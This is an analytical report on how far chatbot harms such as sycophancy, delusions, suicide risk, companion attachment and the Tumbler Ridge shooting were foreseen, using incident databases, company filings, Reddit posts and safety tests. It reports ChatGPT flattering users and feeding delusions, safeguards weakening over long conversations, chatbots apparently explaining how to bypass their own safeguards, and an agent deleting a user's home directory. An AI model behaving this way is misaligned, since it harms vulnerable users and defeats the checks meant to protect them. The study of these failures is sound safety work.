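Each *x* is 1 if only reply A has the feature, −1 if only reply B has it, and 0 if the replies don't differ. Each *β* is the weight of that feature in people's choices. Suppose two replies differ only in that A matches the user's beliefs, and the weight for this is 0.25 (an invented figure). People would then choose A about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if matching them made no difference.

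Sharma and colleagues found that people's choices somewhat favored replies that agreed with the user, but also favored truthful ones. When a user is wrong, training on this data therefore encourages a model both to agree and to tell the truth.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect on a trained model. In the example, people choose the agreeable reply only 56% of the time, but a model trained hard to produce whichever reply scores higher could learn to agree almost every time. This is one way a chatbot could become much more flattering than its raters wanted.

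Later work suggests the original explanation was too simple. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and two other collections, taking into account whether the user's claim was correct. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't always encourage flattery, and the effect depends on who gives the ratings and what they are rating.

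The 2023 paper gave OpenAI good reason to check the effect of adding thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training in April 2025, though OpenAI could not have known from it exactly what would happen. Both groups of researchers had published their test questions, so OpenAI could have run them on the new version before releasing it. The tasks that asked for comments on a user's writing were much closer to what went wrong than the political questions, which might have missed the absurd praise that users noticed.

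### A psychiatrist's guess about delusions

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, even though the user knows it isn't one, and that this contradiction might feed delusions in vulnerable people.

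Østergaard illustrated the idea with invented cases. In one, a person stays up all night with a chatbot, develops a theory that will save the planet, and emails it to a famous politician. Less than two years later, Allan Brooks warned security agencies about mathematics he had developed with ChatGPT.

The editorial was nevertheless a conjecture, and Østergaard himself called it guesswork in 2025. Older delusions about radio and television gave it some historical support. They are part of a pattern that *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* traces back more than a century. But he had no patients whose delusions a chatbot had fed.

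His explanation also differed from the one that many researchers now favour. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) that a user's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. A developer who took the 2023 editorial seriously might have tested whether ChatGPT seemed too human without noticing that it tended to agree with false beliefs.

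*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, found seven articles on the subject. Six were conceptual, and only one tested how chatbots respond to delusions. The search evidently missed some work, but the count suggests that for a long time researchers wrote more about why chatbots might feed delusions than about how often they did.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

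In the cases above, researchers had warned about a general danger. But before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, OpenAI had information about the shooter.

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the account of a teenager who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence. Managers decided against contacting the police, and OpenAI banned the account.

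The teenager attacked a school the following February. The attack killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI then gave the police information about the account. The public learned of the earlier debate from The Wall Street Journal about eight months after it took place.

OpenAI said the messages had not met its threshold for a referral, a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". A company needs some threshold, because people also describe violence when they write thrillers or talk about their fears. If OpenAI reported every such user, police would visit many people who had done nothing wrong, and some users in distress might stop asking for help. To judge whether the threshold was reasonable, an outsider would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and what their owners went on to do, but OpenAI does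 not seem to have published this information.

Within weeks of the attack, the company told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The second account also shows that banning one account may not stop someone from using ChatGPT. In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town, Fortune (2026) reported.

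In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* published some of the conversations, which appeared to show ChatGPT telling the attacker how to get around its safeguards. The article did not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). Two days later, the *Mother Jones* writer was still waiting for answers from OpenAI, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026). If the conversations are genuine, OpenAI's staff had reason to examine the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages.

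In this case, OpenAI clearly noticed the danger first. Journalists could not reveal its decision until after the attack, too late for anyone to use the warning to prevent it.

### How far each harm had progressed

The table shows which of the four stages of identification each harm had reached just before its first prominent outside report. Attachment appears twice because Replika and ChatGPT users raised it at different times. For faked sexual images, the table uses Grok because the first reports, in 2017, concerned a hobbyist's software rather than a company's product.

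| Harm and outside report | Named | Measured | Launch-blocking | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to Replika: users, February 2023 | Yes, by 1976 | No published developer test | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Invented legal cases: *Mata*, 2023 | Yes, in 2021, as false legal information | Partly, in general tests of accuracy | No sign of it | Partly, through warnings to users |
| Suicide and self-harm: Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Yes | Partly, in OpenAI's simpler tests | Unclear | Partly, through refusals and referrals to help |
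| Sycophancy: ChatGPT users, April 2025 | Yes, by 2022 | Yes, in 2022 and 2023 | No | Partly, through OpenAI's instructions to the model |
| Chatbot-related delusions: The New York Times, June 2025 | Yes, in 2023 | Barely | No | Only indirectly, when OpenAI withdrew the April update |
| Romantic talk with children: Reuters, August 2025 | Yes, in Meta's own rules | Unknown | No, because the rules allowed it | Only in part, through a ban on some sexual descriptions |
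| Attachment to GPT-4o: users, August 2025 | Yes, in August 2024 | Yes, in early 2025 | No | Partly, by making GPT-5 less flattering |
| Sexualised images from Grok: X users, December 2025 | Yes, since 2017 | Unknown | No sign of it | No sign of it |

Every harm in the table had been named in advance, but no developer is known to have had a test that covered the form it took and could have blocked a launch. The closest to an exception is grief over a changed companion. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned users' "disappointment" with a chatbot that did not suit their purpose, but Replika's users in 2023 felt that an update had taken away someone they loved. Even so, people had mourned digital pets in the 1990s, so a developer of virtual partners might have guessed that users would grieve.

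Whether a harm had been named is also a generous standard. A more useful one is whether a tester could have learned from the warning what to look for. The research on sycophancy met that standard because it included questions testers could ask and answers they could count. OpenAI's passage on emotional reliance came close because it identified memory and reduced human contact as things to watch. Østergaard's editorial described the danger well but gave developers little to measure, and Weizenbaum's story gave them less.

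### Whether long lists give any guidance

A developer could fairly object that the right warning is easy to find after a harm has occurred. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues gave addictive chatbots the same "anticipated" label as scams, malicious code and mass surveillance, and did not rank the risks by likelihood or severity. The MIT AI Risk Repository later collected hundreds more risks. If a list covers almost everything, almost any harm will seem to have been predicted, but a company with 30 safety testers still won't know from the list what they should work on.

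This defence is reasonable for the earliest warnings. A company doesn't deserve blame for not building a test around a psychiatrist's conjecture in the month it appeared, or around a story about a secretary in the 1960s.

It works less well for OpenAI in April 2025, because the company had already narrowed the list. It had chosen emotional reliance, health and science as the three subjects to discuss in detail under GPT-4o's societal effects. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy, and it was about to change how it used people's ratings, which researchers had linked to sycophancy two years earlier. A developer can set priorities by asking which known harms its next change is likely to make worse, and for this update sycophancy should have been near the top.

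The difficulty of building a test was probably not the obstacle either. The sycophancy test that OpenAI published that August must have been far easier to build than its test of laboratory skills.

Delusions are a harder case, because until the spring of 2025 there was little evidence that they were common enough to take priority over other harms. But OpenAI was better placed than anyone to find out how common they were, because it already had the kind of records it used for its October 2025 estimates. Even a rough earlier estimate would have given it a basis for ranking these harms before reporters and families raised them.

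## Developers' lists of risks compared with recorded harms

Comparing whole lists of risks with a whole collection of recorded harms is a fairer test of foresight than searching for one early warning. In 2025, Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers and researchers had named with the incidents in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, while researchers paid more attention to effects on society. Malicious use took up a smaller share of both groups' lists than of the recorded incidents.

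### Risks in developers' model cards

Rao and colleagues took developers' risks from Hugging Face, a company whose website lets anyone publish an AI model. Publishers can add a model card, which describes what the model does and where it may fail. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards. The researchers searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, but most of the sections they found were empty or copied:

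- 64,116 cards (14%) had a section of this kind.
- 54,448 of these cards gave no real information about risks, usually because the publisher had never filled in the site's template.
- The other 9,668 cards, about 2% of all cards on the site, mentioned risks 37,401 times.
- Only 2,672 cards had a risk section that did not copy another card's.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each risk as a short sentence. The researchers then merged the repeats and published the remaining 2,863 risks as the AI Model Risk Catalog.

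For the comparison, however, the researchers used all 37,401 mentions, reasoning that the same risk can also appear in several research papers or news reports. About nine in ten of these mentions repeat another one. If 500 people publish adapted versions of a popular model and keep its warning about bias, the comparison counts 501 warnings, although perhaps only one developer thought about the problem.

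GPT-4o also sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of risks from research frameworks. It classified each item three times, and the researchers kept any answer it gave at least twice. On a sample of 50 developers' risks, its labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
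|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40%, together with system failures | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | Included above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

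Developers had good reason to write about bias and system failures, since these made up just over half of the incidents. The largest gap in their lists was malicious use. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers and researchers neglect it because it depends on human behaviour, which is hard to predict. Vague wording may also contribute. One card for a video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which describes a capability but not who might exploit it or how. A tester would have to redo most of the work to turn that into a threat model.

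The smaller gap on malicious use, between 17% of researchers' risks and 22% of incidents, may come partly from the labelling. People labelled the researchers' risks, whereas GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the researchers' 967 risks, it put 32 of them (about 3%) under malicious use that people had put elsewhere. If it treated news reports the same way, and did not make as many mistakes in the other direction, the real gap would be smaller. The labelling could not explain why developers mentioned malicious use so rarely.

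The last row of the table matters more for companion chatbots and ChatGPT because it includes emotional reliance. Overreliance and loss of agency made up 7% of researchers' risks but only 2% of incidents, or about 17 of the 869. On this subject, researchers' predictions were a better guide than news reports. Rao and colleagues used the January 2025 version of the database, from three months before an update made ChatGPT flatter users and five months before The New York Times first reported on delusions. A developer who ranked risks by the number of past incidents that month would have put overreliance last.

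The 7% reflects how often researchers wrote about the subject, not how much harm they expected. They often borrowed from one another's frameworks, so a popular idea can appear many times in the repository.

The developers' 0.6% is also weak evidence about the companies behind the best-known chatbots. Most people who write model cards on Hugging Face don't work for frontier laboratories, and the sample leaves out companies' internal records and documents on other websites, such as the GPT-4o system card, in which OpenAI warned about emotional reliance.

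A developer that gives a harm a small share of its list of risks hasn't necessarily overlooked it. If a card had 40 warnings about bias in particular languages and one clear warning about suicidal users, only about 2% of its warnings would concern suicide, but that one warning could be enough to prompt a good test.

### How incident databases collect cases

Which harms count as recorded depends on what gets into an incident database. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) presented the AI Incident Database as a counterpart to aviation's records of its failures. McGregor argued that companies were repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept a shared record of them.

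The AI Incident Database encourages people to submit a case even if they aren't sure that it qualifies. But its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 new incidents, while the next most active named contributor has added 93. The collection therefore depends heavily on what Atherton comes across and has time to enter. The database grew by 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which took its numbering to 1,618 (AI Incident Database, 2026).

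The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it works in several steps each day:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles, groups those about the same event, and passes on about 1,000 events that involve AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have.
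3. The larger model also reads the individual articles. If most of them point to a different answer, the monitor changes the event's label.
4. Another model writes a summary from three leading articles and checks whether the event matches one already in the collection.

The OECD gives two figures for the number of new entries a day, about 10 and about 30. It acknowledges that the entries are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards, and it plans to add court rulings and direct submissions.

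The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that articles published later are likely to appear as separate events. This method works better for a sudden event, such as a car crash, than for a harm that develops over months of conversation. Adam Raine's death made news when his parents sued OpenAI and again three months later, when the company responded to the lawsuit. Unless the software linked the reports, it could record his death as several incidents.

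The choice of collection can greatly change the results. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a third public collection, AIAAIC, and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. *RiskNet* (2026) describes another collection built from news reports. All the figures below use the MIT categories.

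| Collection | Incidents involving malicious use |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, January 2025 (Rao and colleagues) | 22% |
| News reports (*RiskNet*) | At least 30% |
| Three databases combined (Allmendinger and colleagues) | 43% |
| Incidents from those databases that the researchers could match to companies' financial filings | 8% |

The periods and labelling methods differ, so the choice of sources doesn't explain all of this variation. But in the last two rows, which come from the same study, the share falls from 43% to 8% largely because nobody knows whose product many scammers and forgers used. Of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, 1,706 had no named company. A developer who looks only at incidents involving its own products will therefore see far less misuse than someone who reads the whole collection.

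The definitions of the categories matter just as much. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) sorted incidents from the AI Incident Database with DeepMind's taxonomy and traced most of the incidents to people's interaction with AI systems. Harm to human autonomy and integrity was one of the two most common kinds they found, but Rao and colleagues put only 2% of incidents in the closest category in the MIT taxonomy. The database grew between the two studies, but not enough to explain the difference. DeepMind's category probably also covers cases that the MIT taxonomy counts as misuse or discrimination.

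Incident collections also seem to contain few cases like those of Allan Brooks or Replika's users. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 incidents and found that most harmed people who had not used the system themselves, such as the target of a faked image. MIT's incident tracker, which automatically labels the AI Incident Database's cases, classifies about half of them as intentional. The databases don't show whether harm to users in ordinary conversation is less common than these other harms or less likely to reach a reporter.

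*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that developers reported too few of them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that the researchers could match to filings.

### What companies told investors beforehand

Allmendinger and colleagues used documents that companies must publish to test whether particular companies had named a harm before it happened, which a comparison of shares can't show. American securities law requires listed companies to describe any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can be liable for misleading descriptions.

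The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 assigned each incident and each passage about an AI risk to one of the MIT repository's 24 narrower categories, or subdomains. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100 incidents (Cohen's *κ* = 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

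In 45% of these cases, a company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident. In another 5%, it did so only afterwards. In the remaining 50%, it did not mention the risk before the incident or in the next filing.

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of incidents involving technical failures, including false information and security flaws, but for 2% of incidents involving damage to society as a whole, such as disinformation. The rate for overreliance and unsafe use fell in between, at well under half. Tesla warned investors about accidents involving its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly did not mention similar risks from their chatbots.

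Even when companies disclosed a risk in how people interact with AI, they usually described it as a danger to the business. The database contained 38 incidents involving such a risk that had a matching disclosure, and for 35 of them the company named only itself in its filings as a possible victim, for example through lawsuits or lost revenue.

Disclosure has improved, with the share of incidents that had no matching disclosure falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a disclosure can count as a match without being specific. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. The study counts this as a risk that Alphabet had disclosed, because its filing already mentioned that type of harm. Almost half of the valid matches were based on a general sentence about all of a company's AI. Such a sentence may protect the company in court, but it is too general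 to help testers decide what to look for.

An omission doesn't prove that a company failed to foresee a harm either. Lawyers write these filings for investors, and a harm to a few users may be too small to affect the value of a company like Alphabet. A company may have considered the harm in detail elsewhere, as Meta did in its internal rules on romantic conversations with children.

Another large gap for anyone interested in chatbots is that the study excludes OpenAI, which did not file such reports because it was a private company. The researchers linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

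### Harms that people describe on Reddit

People can describe a harm on Reddit without having to interest a reporter. In October 2026, Jacqueline Rowe and colleagues published a taxonomy built from Reddit posts. Four of the five researchers work at Google, and Rowe was a student researcher there, so a developer's own staff were studying complaints about the whole industry.

They began with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Google's model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite then did most of the work:

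1. It picked out about 575,000 posts that seemed to describe a harm from AI or serious distress about one.
2. It labelled six features of each post, such as who had suffered the harm and how severe the author thought it was, and wrote a summary of two or three sentences.
3. It extracted short topics from the summaries, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement", and merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained.
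4. It arranged the 20,000 most common topics into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers did not give it an existing taxonomy to copy.
5. It assigned each post to one or more of these categories.

The computing cost about $3,500, so a company or university could afford to repeat the exercise often. The researchers checked samples from the main steps by hand.

| Task | Result of the check |
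|---|---|
| Picking out posts about AI harms | 70% of the selected posts were relevant |
| Identifying who was using the AI system | 67% correct |
| Labelling the other five features | 81% to 100% correct |
| Summarising posts | 93% factually correct, 96% complete |
| Assigning posts to categories | 89% of labels correct |

If the 70% holds for the whole dataset, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts don't describe an AI harm. Rowe and colleagues accepted this to avoid missing unusual complaints, and expected the later steps to remove irrelevant posts. But only about 4% ended up under "Other", so many irrelevant posts probably received an ordinary label.

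The model may also have missed more relevant posts than the researchers' figures suggest. They report that it caught 97% of them, but they calculated this from 50 selected and 50 rejected posts, whereas in the full collection it rejected about nine posts for every one it selected. The published figures imply one mistake among the 50 rejected posts. At that rate, the model would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught nearer 80%. One mistake is far too few for a reliable estimate, so a larger check of the rejected posts would be useful.

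### How the Reddit taxonomy differs from expert lists

Rowe and colleagues compared their Reddit taxonomy with the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. The taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered eight and did not cover three: the concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. People did post about these three subjects, but too rarely for them to become categories. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the author. People know when they have lost a job or a companion, but hardly anyone can trace a personal loss to the concentration of power in the AI industry.

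The taxonomy also contained several harms that the MIT list lacked or described only in general terms:

- grief when a companion chatbot changes or disappears (8,477 posts)
- unfair pay and penalties from the software that manages delivery drivers and other gig workers (34,023)
- developers' use of personal data for training without consent (8,091)
- exaggerated claims about AI, which often left employees to make unsuitable tools work (12,017)

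None of the expert taxonomies the researchers reviewed had a direct equivalent for grief over a lost chatbot companion. Starting from users' own accounts helps identify such harms, because an expert thinking about dependence will naturally ask what happens while the chatbot is available but may not think to ask what happens when the company withdraws it.

The method can also lose details that users noticed. Sycophancy, which ChatGPT users had made famous during the period the posts cover, appeared among the extracted topics but has no subcategory of its own among the 47. Delusions share a subcategory with suicidal crises and self-harm. A developer that used only the finished taxonomy could miss both sycophancy and delusions, which were among the most important harms of 2025.

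The number of posts also does not show which harms deserve attention first. The largest category, user frustration, contains 259,820 posts, many of them about minor faults or subscription prices. The subcategory for severe mental health crises and self-harm contains 5,393. The model labeled how serious each author considered the harm, but those labels are judgments about the author's tone, not measures of injury.

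Changes over time may be more informative. Posts about autonomous AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as more people let agents act on their computers. One agent deleted a user's home directory while they were away. Posts about grief rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired the model. Smaller increases followed Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers and its later withdrawal of older models.

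Rowe and colleagues found that these surges were visible within days of the change. But they ran the analysis in August 2026, so they showed how quickly the evidence had appeared and did not detect a surge as it happened. They also built the categories from all 18 months of posts, including those from the two largest protests. The method kept only the most common topics, so in July 2025 posts about grief might have been too rare to form a category. This is a serious weakness in an early warning system, because any new harm is rare at first.

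OpenAI noticed the protests over GPT-4o without such a system. A search of this kind would be more useful for complaints scattered across hundreds of forums, where no single group is large enough to attract attention. But it can't establish who first identified a harm, because the posts begin in January 2025, almost two years after Replika's users described the same grief.

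## Why threat models missed harm to ordinary users

A developer can know that a harm exists and still choose tests that can't detect it. Many threat models for chatbots follow a pattern from computer security. An attacker sends a request designed to get something dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon, and the developer checks whether the model refuses.

Testing of this kind usually rests on several assumptions:

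- Harm needs a malicious user.
- One prompt and one reply are enough to test.
- Harm takes the form of a forbidden output.
- A satisfied user is an unharmed one.
- Only extremely severe harms deserve a launch-blocking test.

Few developers would defend all of these, but OpenAI's launch tests in early 2025 largely fitted them.

### A malicious user

In May 2025 OpenAI described its launch-blocking tests as mostly about harm by malicious users. Some of the recorded harms do involve such users, including people who told Grok to undress women in photographs. A threat model with an attacker and a victim describes this misuse well, and xAI could have foreseen it without any new method.

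Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi, and Eugene Torres asked it about the simulation theory. Neither wanted anything dangerous, and the conversations harmed the users themselves. A test that simulates only attackers includes no users like them.

The line between attacker and victim is less clear when a vulnerable person resists a safeguard. OpenAI says Adam Raine bypassed ChatGPT's protections, which would make him an attacker in security terms, but he was also the person in danger. A teenager may turn down help or repeat a request without meaning any harm.

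*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 chatbots respond to teenagers' reactions, using 32,555 simulated conversations. Clinicians wrote the scenarios and an AI model played the teenager. When a chatbot refused a request or suggested outside help, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reaction from the teenager. The copies were identical up to that point, so the teenager's reaction probably explains any difference in what followed.

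When the teenager pushed back, the chatbots failed to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. More than 90% of the chatbots did worse at avoiding emotional dependence when the teenager declined outside help.

When the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that they should focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence, which the instruction named, fell from 54% to 15%. But failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk, which the chatbots had to notice for themselves, stayed at 52%. These rates come from scenarios about risky situations, so they don't show how often real teenagers get bad replies.

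### One prompt and one reply

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly refers someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but many messages later it gives an answer that breaks its rules. In that case, ChatGPT would pass a test that ended after the first reply.

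One likely reason is that a model rereads the conversation before each reply and tends to stay consistent with it. Anthropic tested how well its models could break this pattern by having newer models take over partway through real conversations in which users had told older Claude models about suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. On a similar test using conversations that might contain sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time. Anthropic thinks this partly reflects its decision to make the model push back less.

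In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% on single messages that showed a clear risk, but 56% in longer conversations. The longer tests also checked for more kinds of good behaviour, so length may not explain the whole gap.

A fairer comparison keeps what the user discloses the same and changes only when they disclose it. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, with the help of three community mental health support workers. They scripted a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. For example, a user might mention sleeping badly, eating little and avoiding people. The signs appeared either together in the last message or one at a time, in every fifth message.

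Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. The researchers then assessed the final reply in more than 7,400 conversations.

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested at least some support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
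| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 usually suggested some support even when the signs were spread out, but the support workers mostly wanted something firmer. Their expectations hardly changed in these cases, and only one worker lowered the standard, in a single scenario.

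The low scores may exaggerate the problem. Only the final reply counted, so advice to see a doctor ten messages earlier did not improve a model's score. Peart and colleagues also tested the models without the extra instructions and safeguards that a product such as ChatGPT adds. But both limits applied to both versions of the conversation, and only scoring the final reply alone could easily explain part of the difference between them.

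These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's claim in October 2025, reported by The Decoder, that its updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations. This is probably because OpenAI tested conversations in which the danger was more explicit. A chatbot can fail because its safeguards weaken over a long conversation, or because it never connects several small signs of danger. A long test containing an obvious crisis can detect the first problem but miss the second.

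Earlier studies also found that models do worse in longer conversations. In one that Peart and colleagues describe, three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when they received all of a user's messages in one prompt, but in only 50% when they received them over five turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The single prompt also told them to consider every statement, which probably helped. *MindEval* (2025), a test of mental health support, found that models performed considerably worse when conversations grew from 20 to 40 turns. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that three open models became less safe under persistent pressure, even during stretches when the simulated user's messages became less harmful.

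OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use these notes for a limited time in later conversations. With this and other changes, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

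### Forbidden outputs

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI gave an example of a harmful conversation that contains nothing forbidden. A user who has not slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play and respond with curiosity, which could reinforce the belief. OpenAI said its first safeguards had prioritised acute self-harm, so they did not cover this kind of distress well.

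Rules against particular outputs are still essential. For instance, a chatbot should never give a suicidal person information about methods, however the conversation began. But no sensible rule would forbid ChatGPT from calling a remark "incredibly insightful", as it did early in its conversation with Brooks. The compliment became dangerous because ChatGPT kept repeating it and because of what Brooks came to believe.

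A search for crises would miss much of what is in the logs Moore and colleagues collected from harmed users. Only 69 messages expressed suicidal thoughts, whereas 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. In simulated conversations based on documented cases, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) found that 54.8% of harmful replies came in the first two stages of a crisis, when users expressed distress only indirectly. According to *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), chatbots often cross a boundary gradually, for example by becoming too reassuring or taking on a role like a clinician's.

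Developers can measure such patterns without banning compliments. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) grades conversations on behavior such as emotional manipulation and playing along with delusions, rather than recording only whether the chatbot broke a rule. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 6,237 replies from 705 conversations. When one reply contained a risk factor, the next was more likely to contain it too, and different risk factors tended to appear together. One such reply is weak evidence that a conversation is harming someone, but a developer could reasonably investigate a run of 20.

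### Satisfied users

In its A/B test of the April update, OpenAI treated users' approval as a sign that the update was good for them. Anthropic researchers later had a chance to check this assumption in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for the potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

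The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This could be because people like confident advice, which is often good. A smaller group of conversations gives stronger evidence, because the users' own messages indicated that harm had occurred.

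Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs because of Claude. They gave ratings well below average when they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. One user wrote "it wasn't me". The ratings probably differed because people mark down only the harms they recognise. Brooks would probably have rated ChatGPT highly if asked in his second week.

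The results from Sharma and colleagues show that a high rating can't rule out harm, so a developer needs a separate check, such as asking experts to read a sample of the highest-rated conversations. The results don't show that misleading people raises ratings, because users chose which conversations to rate and the researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated franker replies.

### A high severity threshold

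OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserves its strictest process for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries. A single conversation is unlikely to cause harm on that scale, but ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). A fault that seriously injured one in a million of them would injure more than 1,000 people.

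A trial with 10,000 ordinary users would have only about a 1% chance of including anyone the fault would injure. Developers therefore need to simulate the dangerous situation on purpose, as they do for weapons, even though each injury is far below the threshold.

In mental health too, developers and researchers have concentrated on the most severe cases. OpenAI wrote in the same September 2026 announcement that most evaluations had focused on emergencies, which left a gap in understanding other conversations. Some of those conversations are early stages of an emergency, so a test limited to people already in immediate danger can't show whether a chatbot helped put them there.

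Some harms call for a milder response than biological weapons do. A poor score on emotional reliance could delay a release by two weeks or limit it to a small group, while a serious weapons risk could stop it indefinitely. Both tests would be launch-blocking, but failing the first would cost the company much less.

### Working back from the loss

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that starts with the outcome people want to avoid. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from an accident model that Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. Engineers have used STPA in aviation and other safety-critical fields. Many older methods treat an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors. Leveson's model also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact dangerously.

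An analyst carries out STPA in four steps, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out for advanced AI:

1. Name the losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure. This shows each controller (a person, team or program that makes decisions), the actions it can take, and the feedback it receives.
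3. Find the unsafe control actions. An action may be unsafe if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it too early or late, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why the controller might behave this way, and write safety requirements to prevent it.

The analyst doesn't need to identify an attacker at any step. The method also works for products already in use, so a developer could apply it after the first complaints.

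### An example: validation that continues too long

Suppose the loss is a user's death by suicide. The hazard is that someone at increasing risk relies on a chatbot that confirms their hopelessness. The controller is the chatbot with its safeguards, including software that scans messages for signs of danger. It can validate the user's feelings, question their conclusions, suggest help or switch to a more cautious model. Its feedback is the user's messages.

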